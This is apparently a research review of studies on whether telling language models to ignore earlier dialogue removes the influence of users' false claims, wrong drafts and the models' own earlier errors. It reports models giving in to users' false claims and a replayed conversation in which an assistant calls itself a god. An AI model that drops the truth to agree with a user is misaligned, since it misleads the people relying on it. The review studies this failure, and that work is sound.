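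### Alternative explanations

Conversation length does not explain the gap. When Shnaidman replaced the pushes with the same number of neutral reminders to be factual, the gap averaged −0.007 over all 14 pairs, compared with 0.303 after the pushes.

The gap also doesn't depend on the wrong answer being plausible. In the third of questions where the pushed option was least plausible, its average probability rose from 0.0001 in the clean condition to 0.23 after pressure and an ordinary reset.

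User pressure towards the correct answer also seems to affect models after they are told to ignore it. When the user insisted on the right option and then asked the models to ignore that preference, the option still had an average probability of 0.755. In a clean context, the models chose it only about half the time.

Shnaidman also checked whether merely mentioning the wrong answer would have the same effect. The final message was an ordinary reset in every case.

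| What comes before the reset | Average hysteresis gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.002 |
| An earlier user's claim, quoted with a warning not to treat it as evidence | 0.046 |
| A statement that the option is unsupported or incorrect | 0.072 |
| A remark that some people mention the option | 0.165 |
| Three pushes from the user | 0.303 |

A single neutral remark produced more than half of the effect of pressure, though Shnaidman concludes that merely mentioning an option cannot account for that effect. Even saying that the option was wrong made the models somewhat more likely to choose it, so an instruction to ignore earlier dialogue may do some harm if it repeats the false claim to reject it.

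Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, also found that the way a false claim is presented affects whether a model repeats it. They collected 167 conversations in which a model had given in to a user's false claim. The model repeated the falsehood in 70 cases when the history presented the claim as an assertion and included the model's own agreement, but in only 13 when the history presented it as an unverified quotation.

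To test whether the model was only favoring a letter, Shnaidman shuffled the options after the pressure so that the pushed answer had a new letter. Qwen2.5-1.5B then chose the old letter about as often as chance would predict, but it chose the text of the pushed answer 55% of the time on TruthfulQA and 60% on MMLU-Pro, so the bias follows the content of the claim. Shuffling still helped a little, lowering the probability of the pushed answer on TruthfulQA from 0.72 to 0.49.

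### Adding trusted evidence

The trusted-evidence remedy keeps the whole conversation, repeats the ordinary reset and adds a passage supporting the correct answer. Average accuracy over the 14 pairs was 36.8% with the reset alone and 92.9% with the evidence added. The share of questions on which the model chose the user's answer fell from 41.2% to 4.3%.

Shnaidman built the passages from the benchmarks' own answer keys, so they contained the solution. A real system would have to search for evidence without knowing the answer. It might find nothing relevant or retrieve a false source, and it would have to decide which passages to trust. The result is therefore an upper bound on how much evidence could help while the false claims stay in the history.

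Much of the gain also goes beyond repairing the damage. On MMLU-Pro, the models scored 90% with the evidence, compared with 37% in a clean context. Shnaidman did not test the same evidence without the pressure, so we cannot tell how many of the remaining errors were due to the user. But the models could still use good information that arrived after a false history.

### The user's claims and the model's agreement

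Shnaidman's design cannot separate the effect of the user's pressure from the effect of the model's earlier answers in which it gave in. Some of the gap may come from the model staying consistent with its own mistakes.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models were more likely to keep their own first answer when they could see it than when it was hidden. When the answer was hidden and the model received opposing advice, it changed its answer up to 85% of the time.

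### Written answers

The letter probabilities behind Shnaidman's scores do not always match the answer a model would write. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that the most probable first letter differed from the written choice in 51% of cases for Llama2-7B-Chat. The mismatch varies by model. In *Look at the Text* (2024), an early Gemma model scored 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by written answer, while Mistral-7B scored 53.2% and 53.6%. Shnaidman asks for only the letter, which should reduce the mismatch, and uses the same scoring before and after each remedy.

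Dutta and colleagues used written answers instead. They selected questions that a model had answered correctly in two different wordings, had a user push a false answer for up to four turns, and saved the conversation as soon as the model accepted the false answer. They then asked the question again, telling the model to answer from its own knowledge, "disregarding any prior claims". Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly in 16 of 46 cases with the full history, and in 42 of 46 when a neutral exchange replaced that history. The Qwen and DeepSeek models showed no reliable difference.

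Written answers also show hesitancy that letter probabilities miss. In an earlier run with five models, Dutta and colleagues collected 126 answers given after the full history and the instruction to disregard it. Of these, 68 were correct, 20 repeated the false claim, 36 declined to answer or hedged, and 2 gave some other answer. The exact proportions are uncertain because Llama 3.2 3B had only 7 correct answers out of 46 in this run, before the team corrected its set-up.

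Accepting a user's false claim and failing to recover from it are separate weaknesses. Llama 3.2 3B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model both adopted the false answer on more than 90% of the questions they had first answered correctly. When asked again in the same conversation, the DeepSeek model was right in all 62 cases, while Llama was right in only 24 of 300.

### Newer and larger models

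All of Shnaidman's models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models give way less often in the first place. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) tested 60 models from 13 companies in conversations where a user repeats a demand over four turns. More capable models tended to give way less often, with rank correlations of −0.64 and −0.69 in two sets of scenes. In two scenes, the user insists on a falsehood, either that 5 × 9 is 54 or that water boils at 100 degrees everywhere. Anthropic's models since the 4.5 generation held firm in both, as did at least seven of the nine OpenAI models from 2026.

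A model that resists the user's false claims adds fewer mistakes of its own to the history, but Parikh's facts are easy, and the scenes end before anyone asks the model to ignore the pressure. Dutta and colleagues tested recovery in six newer models of moderate size, from the Gemma 4, GPT-OSS and Qwen 3.6 and 3.8 families. These models adopted a false answer in 87 conversations. They answered correctly in 79 of those cases when asked again with the history in place, and in 75 when asked the same question in a fresh conversation.

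## Does it stop a model from repeating its own mistakes?

In a direct test with video questions, telling a model to ignore its earlier answers brought no detectable improvement. Telling it that a particular answer is wrong works better, but the benefit varies by subject. After such a warning, six reasoning models regained on average between 11% and 21% of their losses on competition mathematics and did better than their clean baseline on general knowledge.

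### How models hold on to a wrong answer

In *The Cost of Conversation*, Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which the user says only true things, so any errors in the history come from the model. The user asks a vague question about a short video, such as which object the user has in mind, and then gives two to seven clues, one per turn. The model replies after each clue, and only its last answer counts. The same 24 frames of the video stay in its input, so it can check an early guess against them at any time.

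*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) had earlier split text tasks into pieces in a similar way. Its 15 models averaged about 90% when given the whole task at once and 65% when a simulated user revealed it bit by bit. On the video questions, 18 models averaged 50.0% when one message listed all the clues and 39.3% in conversation.

Part of the problem is that models guess too early. In seven-turn dialogues about computer-generated videos of colliding objects, 87% of first replies already named a specific answer, though several candidates still fitted the first clue. When a later clue ruled out their answer, open models repeated it in 29% to 65% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 15% of cases, and the reasoning models Grok-4.3 and o3 in 21% and 22%.

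Models were less likely to drop a wrong answer after giving it several times. They changed it on the next turn 61.5% of the time after giving it once, but only 23.5% of the time after giving it for four or more turns in a row. Harder questions also produce longer runs of wrong answers, so this trend alone does not show that repetition makes a mistake harder to drop. But when Suresh and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with a consistent wrong answer, final accuracy fell for all six models they tested, by 2.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 28.9 points for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B.

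### Telling the model to ignore its earlier answers

Suresh and colleagues tested the instruction to "ignore your earlier answers" with Qwen3-VL-8B on 300 of the seven-turn dialogues. Accuracy was 58.0% (174 correct answers) without the instruction and 54.7% (164) with it. They don't report a confidence interval or where in the prompt they put the instruction.

Because the same 300 dialogues appear in both conditions, the uncertainty depends on how many answers switched between right and wrong. A net loss of ten correct answers would be statistically significant at the usual threshold only if roughly 25 or fewer answers had switched. That is unlikely, because another remedy in the study switched about 20% of this model's answers, which would be 60 out of 300. At that rate, the 95% confidence interval for the instruction's effect runs from about −8 to +2 points.

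The drop is therefore probably indistinguishable from zero, but the interval also makes a useful gain unlikely. Deleting the model's earlier replies and keeping the user's messages raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by about 11 points on each of the two tasks with this kind of video. The model should have lost little by obeying the instruction, since all the clues are in the user's messages. But the instruction was tested on only one small model and in one wording, and a stronger model might follow it better.

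### Correcting the answer or hiding it

In a smaller test, Suresh and colleagues had the user name the model's wrong answer just before the last clue, say it was incorrect and ask for a revision using all the clues. They compared this correction with removing the model's earlier replies.

| Model | Replies kept | Replies kept, user corrects | Replies removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43.3% | 46.0% | 48.7% |
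| InternVL3.5-8B | 28.7% | 40.0% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.7% | 49.3% | 51.3% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 15.0% | 16.0% | 37.0% |

With 150 questions for the first three models and 100 for LLaVA-Video-7B, only InternVL's gain from correction is clearly larger than chance would produce. For the first three models, the results for correction and removal are too close to tell which works better. Correction also required the answer key, because the simulated user had to know which guesses were wrong. An instruction to ignore all earlier answers doesn't require the key, but it also doesn't give the model information about which answers were wrong.

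The table's 22-point gain for LLaVA-Video-7B shrank to 2.2 points in a larger test with 3,218 questions, so the table is a poor guide to how much that model gains. In the larger test, the software masked the earlier replies by leaving their tokens out of the model's computation. Every other token kept its original position number, so a shift in the positions of the remaining text cannot explain the gains. Masking prevents the earlier replies from directly influencing the final answer, which an instruction to ignore them cannot guarantee.

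| Model | All clues in one message | Replies kept | Replies masked | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.1% | 44.5% | 49.7% | 68% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 57.0% | 40.2% | 52.8% | 75% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2% | 34.6% | 43.6% | 58% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 31.3% | 22.4% | 24.6% | 25% |

Masking does not recover the whole loss because the clues are still spread over several messages. Restating all the clues in the last message, with the model's replies still in place, raised InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy from 35.1% to 46.8%, slightly more than deleting the replies did. For Qwen3-VL-8B, restating the clues added only 1.6 points.

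This restatement comes from Laban and Hayashi, who call it Recap. Their Snowball version repeats all the earlier information at every turn. Both add a clean copy of what the user has said but leave the model's mistakes in the conversation. In their main simulations, Laban and Hayashi gave the models no advice about handling the conversation, because in practice an operator would not know in advance that the models needed it.

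### Acknowledging a correction without acting on it

A model may accept a correction and still produce an answer that depends on the old mistake. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, give the example of a user who wants help with a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes a board meeting and writes for executives. The user then explains that the review concerns a failed software rollout. The assistant adds the causes of the failure but keeps the reassuring tone of a board paper. (This team is not the one behind TruthfulQA.)

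One study tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash on writing, planning and coding tasks that begin with an ambiguous request and clarify it later. In coding, the models acknowledged the correction in 93.5% of cases and revised their work in 86.4%, so they acknowledged it without revising in between 7.1% and 13.6% of cases. In planning, the acknowledgement rate was 3.1 points higher than the revision rate. In writing, the models acknowledged the correction in 84.0% of cases and revised their work in 94.3%, so they made the change without mentioning it in at least 10.3% of cases.

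Lin and colleagues suggest that code is harder to revise because an early assumption shapes its interfaces and data structures, whereas a writer can change one sentence without changing the rest. The gaps are small, and the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was one of the two models tested. The gaps still show that a reply such as "You're right, I'll disregard that" is weak evidence that the model has disregarded anything.

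The same paper has a more encouraging result. After the clarification, Lin and colleagues told the model to discard its prior assumptions and rebuild its answer from the clarified request. The success rate rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the judge no longer found traces of the old interpretation. Nearly three quarters of the answers still failed, apparently for reasons other than leftover assumptions. Lin and colleagues describe the test as small and do not present the instruction as a general solution. The user had also just supplied the right interpretation, which gave the model more help than a bare request to ignore the history would.

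### Wrong drafts and reasoning models

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models that reason before they answer. Each model had to solve problems after reading one or two wrong draft solutions. The eight tasks were four sets of competition mathematics (AIME and HMMT, from 2024 and 2025), graduate-level science (GPQA), general academic knowledge (MMLU-Redux), reasoning about code (CRUXEval-I) and the number puzzle Game of 24. The proprietary models were tested only on the competition mathematics.

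Cheng and colleagues took drafts from the three open models that did best on each task and kept only problems that those models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. They prompted the model to check each draft step by step, give a verdict of correct or incorrect, and then present its own solution.

One wrong draft cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open OpenAI model, from 58.6% to 20.5% on HMMT 2025. GPT-5 fell from 91.1% to 84.8% on the same test, but only from 88.8% to 88.1% on AIME 2024, a difference of one answer in 160 (ten problems with 16 attempts at each). A second wrong draft often lowered accuracy further. Qwen3-32B scored 70.6% on MMLU-Redux with no draft, 40.5% with one and 22.0% with two.

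Three other models wrote the drafts in this test, so GPT-OSS-20B's losses came from their errors. In a separate test, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own previous solution, whether right or wrong, and its accuracy fell gradually from round to round. A majority vote over independent attempts, by contrast, became more accurate as the number of attempts grew.

### Labelling the draft as wrong

Cheng and colleagues told the models about the errors in advance to test whether they had simply failed to notice them. The new prompt describes the draft or its final answer as "INCORRECT" six times. The model must still look for the mistake and may still reuse sound ideas, but it may not copy the final answer. The table gives averages over the six open models in this test and the recovery fraction calculated from those averages.

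| Task | No draft | Wrong draft | Wrong draft, labelled | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 65.0% | 42.3% | 45.1% | 12% |
| AIME 2025 | 60.9% | 39.9% | 42.9% | 14% |
| HMMT 2024 | 43.5% | 33.1% | 34.3% | 11% |
| HMMT 2025 | 59.2% | 43.3% | 46.7% | 21% |
| CRUXEval-I | 69.1% | 51.2% | 59.4% | 45% |
| Game of 24 | 77.6% | 46.3% | 65.0% | 60% |
| GPQA | 54.8% | 33.1% | 47.4% | 66% |
| MMLU-Redux | 63.7% | 31.6% | 69.3% | 117% |

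The effect varies widely between models, which the averages don't show. On HMMT 2025, Nvidia's Nemotron-32B rose from 65.5% to 77.1%, regaining 78% of what it had lost from its score of 80.4% with no draft. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 48.5% to 40.0% when the prompt labelled the draft.

The instruction to check the draft may explain some of this. On AIME 2024, GPT-OSS-120B scored 66.3% with no draft, 57.5% with a wrong draft it did not have to check, 43.8% when it had to check the draft, and 25.0% when the draft it had to check was also labelled as wrong. Cheng and colleagues note that checking makes the response longer, which can itself reduce accuracy. The labelled prompt is an imperfect substitute for an instruction to ignore the draft, because it makes the model study the draft. A prompt that told the model to skip the draft might have done better, at least with the GPT-OSS models.

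Even when a draft was labelled as wrong, the models' solutions to the Game of 24 resembled it. In this game, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, so each solution can be drawn as a tree of operations. Cheng and colleagues counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another, where changing a plus to a minus is one edit. Solutions written after reading a labelled draft were closer to it than solutions written without it, so a draft could influence a model's method even if the model did not copy its wrong answer.

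### Why general knowledge was different

On MMLU-Redux, five of the six models scored higher with the labelled wrong draft than with no draft. The exception was GPT-OSS-20B, which scored 50.8% with the draft and 58.9% without it. Cheng and colleagues point out that this test relies more on knowledge than on reasoning. A model that recalls a fact does not need to work through a series of steps, so it relies less on the faulty steps in a draft.

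The label also reveals part of the answer. MMLU questions have four options, and ruling one out raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 33%. It helps even more when the model's main candidates are the right option and the one in the draft, which is likely here because Cheng and colleagues chose questions that strong models sometimes get wrong. A fairer baseline would replace the draft with a note that a particular option is wrong, but they did not test that. GPQA also has four options, yet the models regained only two thirds of their loss there, so elimination is probably not the whole explanation.

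This is the study's most hopeful result for factual conversations. It applies when someone can point to the false statement, and a general instruction to ignore earlier dialogue does not point to one. It may also depend on the model reasoning before it answers. The older models Shnaidman tested had to reply with a single letter, and they rarely recovered fully even after the user retracted the false claim.

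### Rewriting and filtering the draft

Cheng and colleagues also tried two ways of cleaning the draft before the model used it. In the first, the model rewrites the draft to fix any mistakes, then solves the problem using the new version. In the second, the model writes a general plan without seeing the draft, picks out the draft's steps that are correct and fit the plan, and solves the problem using only those steps.

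Neither rewriting nor filtering includes the instruction to check the draft in the final prompt, so both should be compared with a condition that has a wrong draft and no such instruction. Averaged over the same six models and eight tasks, accuracy was 40.9% in that condition, 52.2% after rewriting and 59.5% after filtering, compared with 61.7% with no draft. Rewriting recovered 54% of the accuracy lost to the wrong draft, and filtering recovered 89%. Labelling the draft recovered 52% of the loss, measured from a slightly lower starting accuracy.

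Rewriting helped little on MMLU-Redux, leaving accuracy at 32.3%. The model starts from the wrong answer and may only refine it. Filtering probably works better because it begins with a plan that the draft has not influenced. Even with filtering, however, Qwen3-32B reached only 39.1% on MMLU-Redux, far below its 70.6% with no draft. Both methods at least double the computation, because the model must process each draft before it starts on the answer.

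### Training a model to start again

Instead of instructing a model to set aside a bad draft, researchers can try to train it to do so. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples, half with correct drafts and half with wrong ones. Each example began with an accurate check of the draft. If the draft was right, the example then reused its answer. If it was wrong, the example continued with a solution the model had written without seeing any draft.

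| Competition | No draft, before training | Wrong draft, before and after | Correct draft, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.9% | 17.5% → 40.6% | 73.1% → 50.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9% | 18.8% → 20.7% | 73.6% → 49.0% |
| HMMT 2024 | 40.2% | 13.3% → 19.2% | 70.3% → 44.9% |
| HMMT 2025 | 58.6% | 21.2% → 27.8% | 76.8% → 49.1% |

The training helped a lot with wrong drafts on AIME 2024 and modestly elsewhere. With correct drafts, it lowered scores by 22 to 28 points, even though half the training examples had taught the model to reuse a correct answer. On three of the four competitions, the trained model did worse with a correct draft than the original model did with no draft. Its improved resistance to wrong drafts therefore came partly from losing the benefit of correct ones.

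### Why thinking helped in one task and not another

These losses seem to conflict with the finding by Sinha and colleagues that thinking removes self-conditioning. The Qwen3 models in *Contextual Drag* also had thinking enabled, yet a wrong draft lowered Qwen3-32B's AIME 2024 score from 65.0% to 41.3%.

In Sinha's running-total task, a wrong total from an earlier turn is only a bad example, and the model can do the next step correctly without finding or repairing the old mistake. In *Contextual Drag*, by contrast, a wrong draft is an attempt at the same problem the model must solve. The model has to recognize the flaw in the draft's plausible reasoning and find another approach, on problems that strong models often fail anyway.

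The prompts differ too, since Cheng and colleagues required the model to examine the draft. They also removed the hidden reasoning behind the draft. Sinha and colleagues suggested this kind of removal as one explanation, but it is evidently not enough to protect a thinking model from a wrong draft.

The video study fits this account. The two models that lost the least accuracy in conversation, o3 and Grok-4.3, both reason before answering. They lost 3.9 and 5.2 points, compared with 11.5 for GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off, though the models differ in other ways too. The size of o3's loss also depended on the task. When asked the time of an event in the computer-generated videos, o3 did as well in conversation as with all the clues in one message. Finding the start and end of an action in a home video was a much harder task for it, and there its accuracy fell from 28.3% with all the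 clues in one message to 15.4% in conversation.

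## Why does ignored text still affect the answer?

An instruction to ignore the history can reduce the influence of earlier text on the model's computation but can't eliminate it. False text can still affect the answer in at least three ways: the model may copy a stated answer, continue a pattern of errors, or reuse the structure of a mistaken argument. An instruction that prevents one of these may not prevent the others.

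Some of the evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers change the input or something inside the model and see whether the answer changes. Other evidence is correlational, showing that something inside the model varies with the answers but not that it causes them.

### How the model combines the instruction with the history

The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its representation, and updates that list in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. At the position where the model predicts the next word, a head gives every position p in the input a weight αₚ and adds up what those positions supply, vₚ:

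head output = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

No step in the model's computation deletes the earlier dialogue. Each attention head gives the positions it reads positive weights that add up to 1. In the Eiffel Tower example, those positions include the false date 1899, the user's latest question and the words "ignore the earlier conversation". The instruction changes the representations from which a head computes its weights, so 1899 might get a weight of 0.02 instead of 0.20, but never exactly zero. A model such as Llama-3.1-8B has about a thousand heads, each with its own weights. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities.

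The order of the text also matters, because a token's representation can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. A system prompt can therefore influence how the model represents every message that follows. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) points out that later tokens cannot revise what the model has already computed at an earlier position. An instruction in the last user message can only change how the model uses its existing representations of the earlier messages.

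Giving 1899 a low weight at the last step may not be enough, because it may already have influenced the replies in between. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found signs of such indirect influence when they gave five open models a question with unrelated text before it. Blocking attention heads in the middle layers from attending to that text at the final position raised the logit of the right answer by at most 0.17. Replacing the output of the same heads with their output for the question alone recovered 41% to 90% of the loss. So most of the harm in those layers did not depend on attending to the text directly at the last step.

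The same team found that about ten attention heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, accounted for a disproportionate share of the lost accuracy. These heads normally attended mainly to the question, but when text was added, some of their attention shifted to it and their support for the right answer weakened. Blocking them from attending to the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average across four tasks. This required intervening inside the model, and nothing suggests that a written instruction can target those heads as precisely.

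### Copying a stated answer

Language models tend to give a higher probability to any word that has already appeared in the input. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, measured this in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models by putting a sentence or a single word before a question. If the question was which continent Greece is on, the sentence "Japan is in Asia" made "Asia" a more likely answer, and so did the word "Asia" alone. Even a random word such as "Promotion" became more likely. These words usually started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and including them in the input could multiply it by 10 to 100.

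False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. For example, "Japan is in Africa" promoted "Africa" more than the true sentence promoted "Asia". To test whether copying caused the effect, Niu and colleagues switched off between 3% and 10% of the attention heads. The effect weakened sharply, and the models answered much as they did without the added text.

Copying probably explains part of Shnaidman's finding that mentioning an option, even to say it was wrong, made the models more likely to choose it.

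Earlier text can help or harm, depending on what it contains. Kukreja and colleagues illustrate this by placing different text before the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is" and measuring how the logit of "Berlin" changes.

| Text before the question | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
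| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

With all other logits unchanged, a fall of 2.6 would cut the odds of "Berlin" by a factor of about 13. The false statement does more harm than its figure reflects, because it also promotes "Munich" as a rival answer. This is a single example, so the exact numbers matter less than the differences in direction.

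### Outdated values that remain in use

Dokme and Heck studied what happens when a user replaces an earlier detail, such as the area in which to look for a hotel. They built 214 pairs of dialogues for each of eight models. Both dialogues in a pair gave the same first value in the same place, but the closing message kept that value in one and replaced it in the other. They then masked the first value so that later positions could not attend to it.

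Masking lowered the model's preference for the first value by 14.66 units of log-probability when the value was still current and by 6.31 when the user had replaced it. Masking random text of the same length had almost no effect. Dokme and Heck caution that hiding the only mention of a value should weaken it in either case, so the difference between the two figures is the important result. The update removed more than half of the old value's influence, but the remaining 6.31 units still change the odds by a factor of about 550.

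Immediately after an update, all eight models depended more on the new mention of a value than on the old one. Four turns later, four models showed no clear difference and the other four depended more on the old mention. Some of this shift may be harmless, because a model can also pick up the new value from later turns that repeat it. Like the masking of earlier replies in the video study, these tests are interventions and show that earlier text affected the output.

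The study's other evidence is correlational. Simple classifiers trained on the model's representations could still identify the old value at its original position 87% to 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At the position where the model was about to act, they identified which of two values was current with only 51% to 59% accuracy on a controlled test. Some models still chose well. Llama-70B picked the current value in both dialogues of 72% of the pairs, compared with 3% for Qwen-7B, so a classifier's failure to find information does not show that the model lacks it.

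### Continuing a pattern of errors

A model can also go wrong without copying any particular answer, because its earlier replies serve as examples of how to reply. Sinha and colleagues demonstrated this effect, called self-conditioning, by intervention.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a matching change inside Google's Gemma 3 27B. Using basic yes-or-no questions, they found a direction in the model's representations that separated true answers from false ones. They then replayed a conversation, written elsewhere, in which the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. On questions about chakras, the model's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0%, and its representations flipped, putting false answers on the "true" side. Accuracy on general factual questions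 fell only from 99% to 95%.

Science fiction stories changed the representations much less than these conversations did, so the model's apparent role seems to matter as well as the content. In another test, telling the model that it was "opposite day" weakened the separation between true and false answers, and two sample exchanges with reversed answers then flipped it. A history full of errors contains many such examples, which all work against the instruction to ignore it.

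Lampinen and colleagues also tried a late correction. They added a message asking the model to review the conversation for problems, followed by a scripted reply in which the assistant criticised its earlier answers. The representations moved substantially back towards the truth but did not fully recover. An instruction to ignore earlier dialogue gives the model less help, because it does not include a scripted self-criticism.

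Replaying the conversation changes the model's input, so the experiment shows that the conversation affected both the answers and the representations. The evidence linking the representations to the answers is only correlational, because the team measured the representations while the model was processing an answer it had already been given. In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues altered representations before the answer. The same change pushed the model towards "yes" on chakra questions in an empty context and towards "no" after the chakra conversation.

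*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) provides some causal evidence from a related problem. It reports that changing a model's internal representation of whether its own answer is true affects whether it retracts the answer. A general request to ignore errors may therefore fail if the conversation has led the model to represent a false statement as true.

### Inheriting a mistaken argument

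A model may drop a wrong answer but keep the reasoning that led to it. Suppose the model earlier calculated the Eiffel Tower's age from 1887, when construction began, and also subtracted incorrectly. If the user says only that the result is wrong, the model may fix the subtraction but still count from 1887.

Cheng and colleagues found that new solutions resembled the wrong drafts the models had read, even when the prompt labelled those drafts as wrong. They compared solutions written with and without a draft, so the evidence for this route comes from an intervention on the input. It does not identify which parts of the model carry the draft's structure into the new solution.

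### A switch between context and knowledge

An instruction to ignore text can still work well in a simple case. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, gave models a question, a false passage, and an instruction either to ignore the passage or to answer only from it. If the passage says that the capital of France is London, the right answer is Paris under the first instruction and London under the second. A model got credit for a question only if it answered correctly under both instructions.

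After further training on 2,048 examples, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on about 90% of the questions. With ten worked examples in the prompt and no further training, it succeeded on about 88%. It did worse with only the instruction.

To see how the instruction works, Minder and colleagues ran the same passage and question with each of the two instructions and swapped parts of the computation between the runs. Swapping the output of the attention heads in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer between London and Paris. Later layers then retrieved the answer. Which source the model used depended largely on the representation's position along a single direction in layer 16.

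The researchers then removed the instruction from the prompt and set that number by hand. A value of −6 made the model rely on its own knowledge, and +6 made it follow the passage. With this method, the ordinary chat model, which had not been trained on the task, gave both correct answers for 73% of the questions, far more than it did with the written instruction. So the model could often set the false passage aside, but the instruction did not reliably make it do so. Minder and colleagues found similar switches in a Mistral and a Gemma model.

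This is strong evidence from intervention, but it concerns an easier problem than ignoring the errors in a conversation. Each passage contradicted one fact that the model usually knew, and the answer was a word or two. The models did worse on arithmetic, where the false statement might affect only one step of the calculation. Switching between relying on the passage and relying on its own knowledge would not by itself let a model keep the true parts of a conversation while rejecting the false ones.

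### Why irrelevant text is easier to discount

Early results with instructions to ignore text were encouraging, partly because the text was irrelevant. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school math problems, in many variations. For example, a problem about tickets for fairground rides might also mention how far a neighbor travels to the bus station.

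With step-by-step reasoning, the OpenAI model code-davinci-002 solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. Telling it to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" raised its accuracy on the altered problems to 77.8%, recovering 24% of the lost accuracy. The share of problems it solved in every variation rose from 6% to 15%. A sentence that only described the task, without mentioning irrelevant information, made no significant difference.

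Irrelevant sentences lowered accuracy more when they were close to the problem's topic. Without the instruction, the model solved 80.7% of problems when the added sentence was off-topic, such as one about someone's shoe size, and 63.1% when it was on-topic.

A relevant error is even harder to ignore than irrelevant text. The model can tell from the question alone that a neighbor's journey is irrelevant to the price of a ride. But a question about when the Eiffel Tower opened calls for a year, so to reject 1899, the model has to know the right year or have some other reason to doubt it. Shi and colleagues could therefore use the same instruction for every problem, whereas "ignore the errors" helps only a model that can find them.

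Measurements of attention fit this explanation. In the models that Kukreja and colleagues examined, certain attention heads gave high weight to words of the expected type, such as a city when the question asked for a capital, even if the surrounding text was not about capitals. Those heads gave little weight to unrelated text, but the study found that it still did harm. The measurements are also correlational, so they don't establish that this pattern of attention caused the wrong answers.

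### Wording and the authority of the system prompt

An ignore instruction in the system prompt works only if the model gives the system prompt priority over the rest of the conversation. Liu, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *IHDec*, measured this priority by deleting one source of text at a time, such as the system prompt or the user's messages. They defined the influence of a source R as

influence(R) = JSD(P with the full input, P without R)

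P is the set of probabilities for the reply's first token, and JSD (Jensen-Shannon divergence) measures how far apart two such sets are. The system prompt's influence is zero if deleting it leaves these probabilities unchanged.

The researchers applied this to a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to respect the order of authority. When the model obeyed the system prompt in a single exchange, that prompt usually had more influence than the user's text. In longer conversations, the system prompt no longer had more influence on average, even when the model obeyed it. Part of this change may be because longer conversations contain more user text to delete.

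These deletions are interventions, but the link between low influence and disobedience is a correlation. The team's remedy tests that link more directly by adjusting the logits to favour the system prompt when lower-priority text has more influence. On conversations with conflicting instructions, this raised the compliance of the standard Llama-3.1-8B from 31.2% to 50.7%.

Strengthening the wording was less reliable. The table shows how often models followed the higher-priority instruction when instructions conflicted, with and without extra text in the system prompt about which instructions take priority.

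| Model | One exchange, standard prompt | One exchange, extra wording | Several turns, standard prompt | Several turns, extra wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.1% | 15.7% | 31.2% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.3% | 39.7% | 23.1% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.7% | 48.9% | 25.8% | 27.5% |

The extra wording helped both Qwen models. Over several turns, though, Qwen3-8B gained very little and Llama's score fell by more than half. Llama also did worse with the extra wording when no instructions conflicted, so the wording may have confused the model in general. Priority does not always weaken as a conversation gets longer, since the standard Llama model did better over several turns than in one exchange. All these tests concern rules such as how to end a reply, and Liu and colleagues did not ask the models to ignore false statements.

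More specific instructions have also had mixed results. Cheng and colleagues found that labelling a draft as wrong helped models on several tasks. But when Park and colleagues prompted models to reconsider the remaining evidence, the results were not consistently better than with a general instruction to be accurate.

### Placement and repetition

Putting the instruction or a correction last may not solve the problem, because models do not always favour the latest text. Liu and colleagues attribute the declining influence of the system prompt to a bias towards recent text, but models show the opposite tendency in other tasks. In *Unable to Forget*, models read a stream of changing values for 46 items and had to report the latest value of each. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of values per item rose from 3 to as many as 400, and most wrong answers were earlier values. The decline persisted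 when the researchers first had the models describe the task, so misunderstanding the request was not the main cause.

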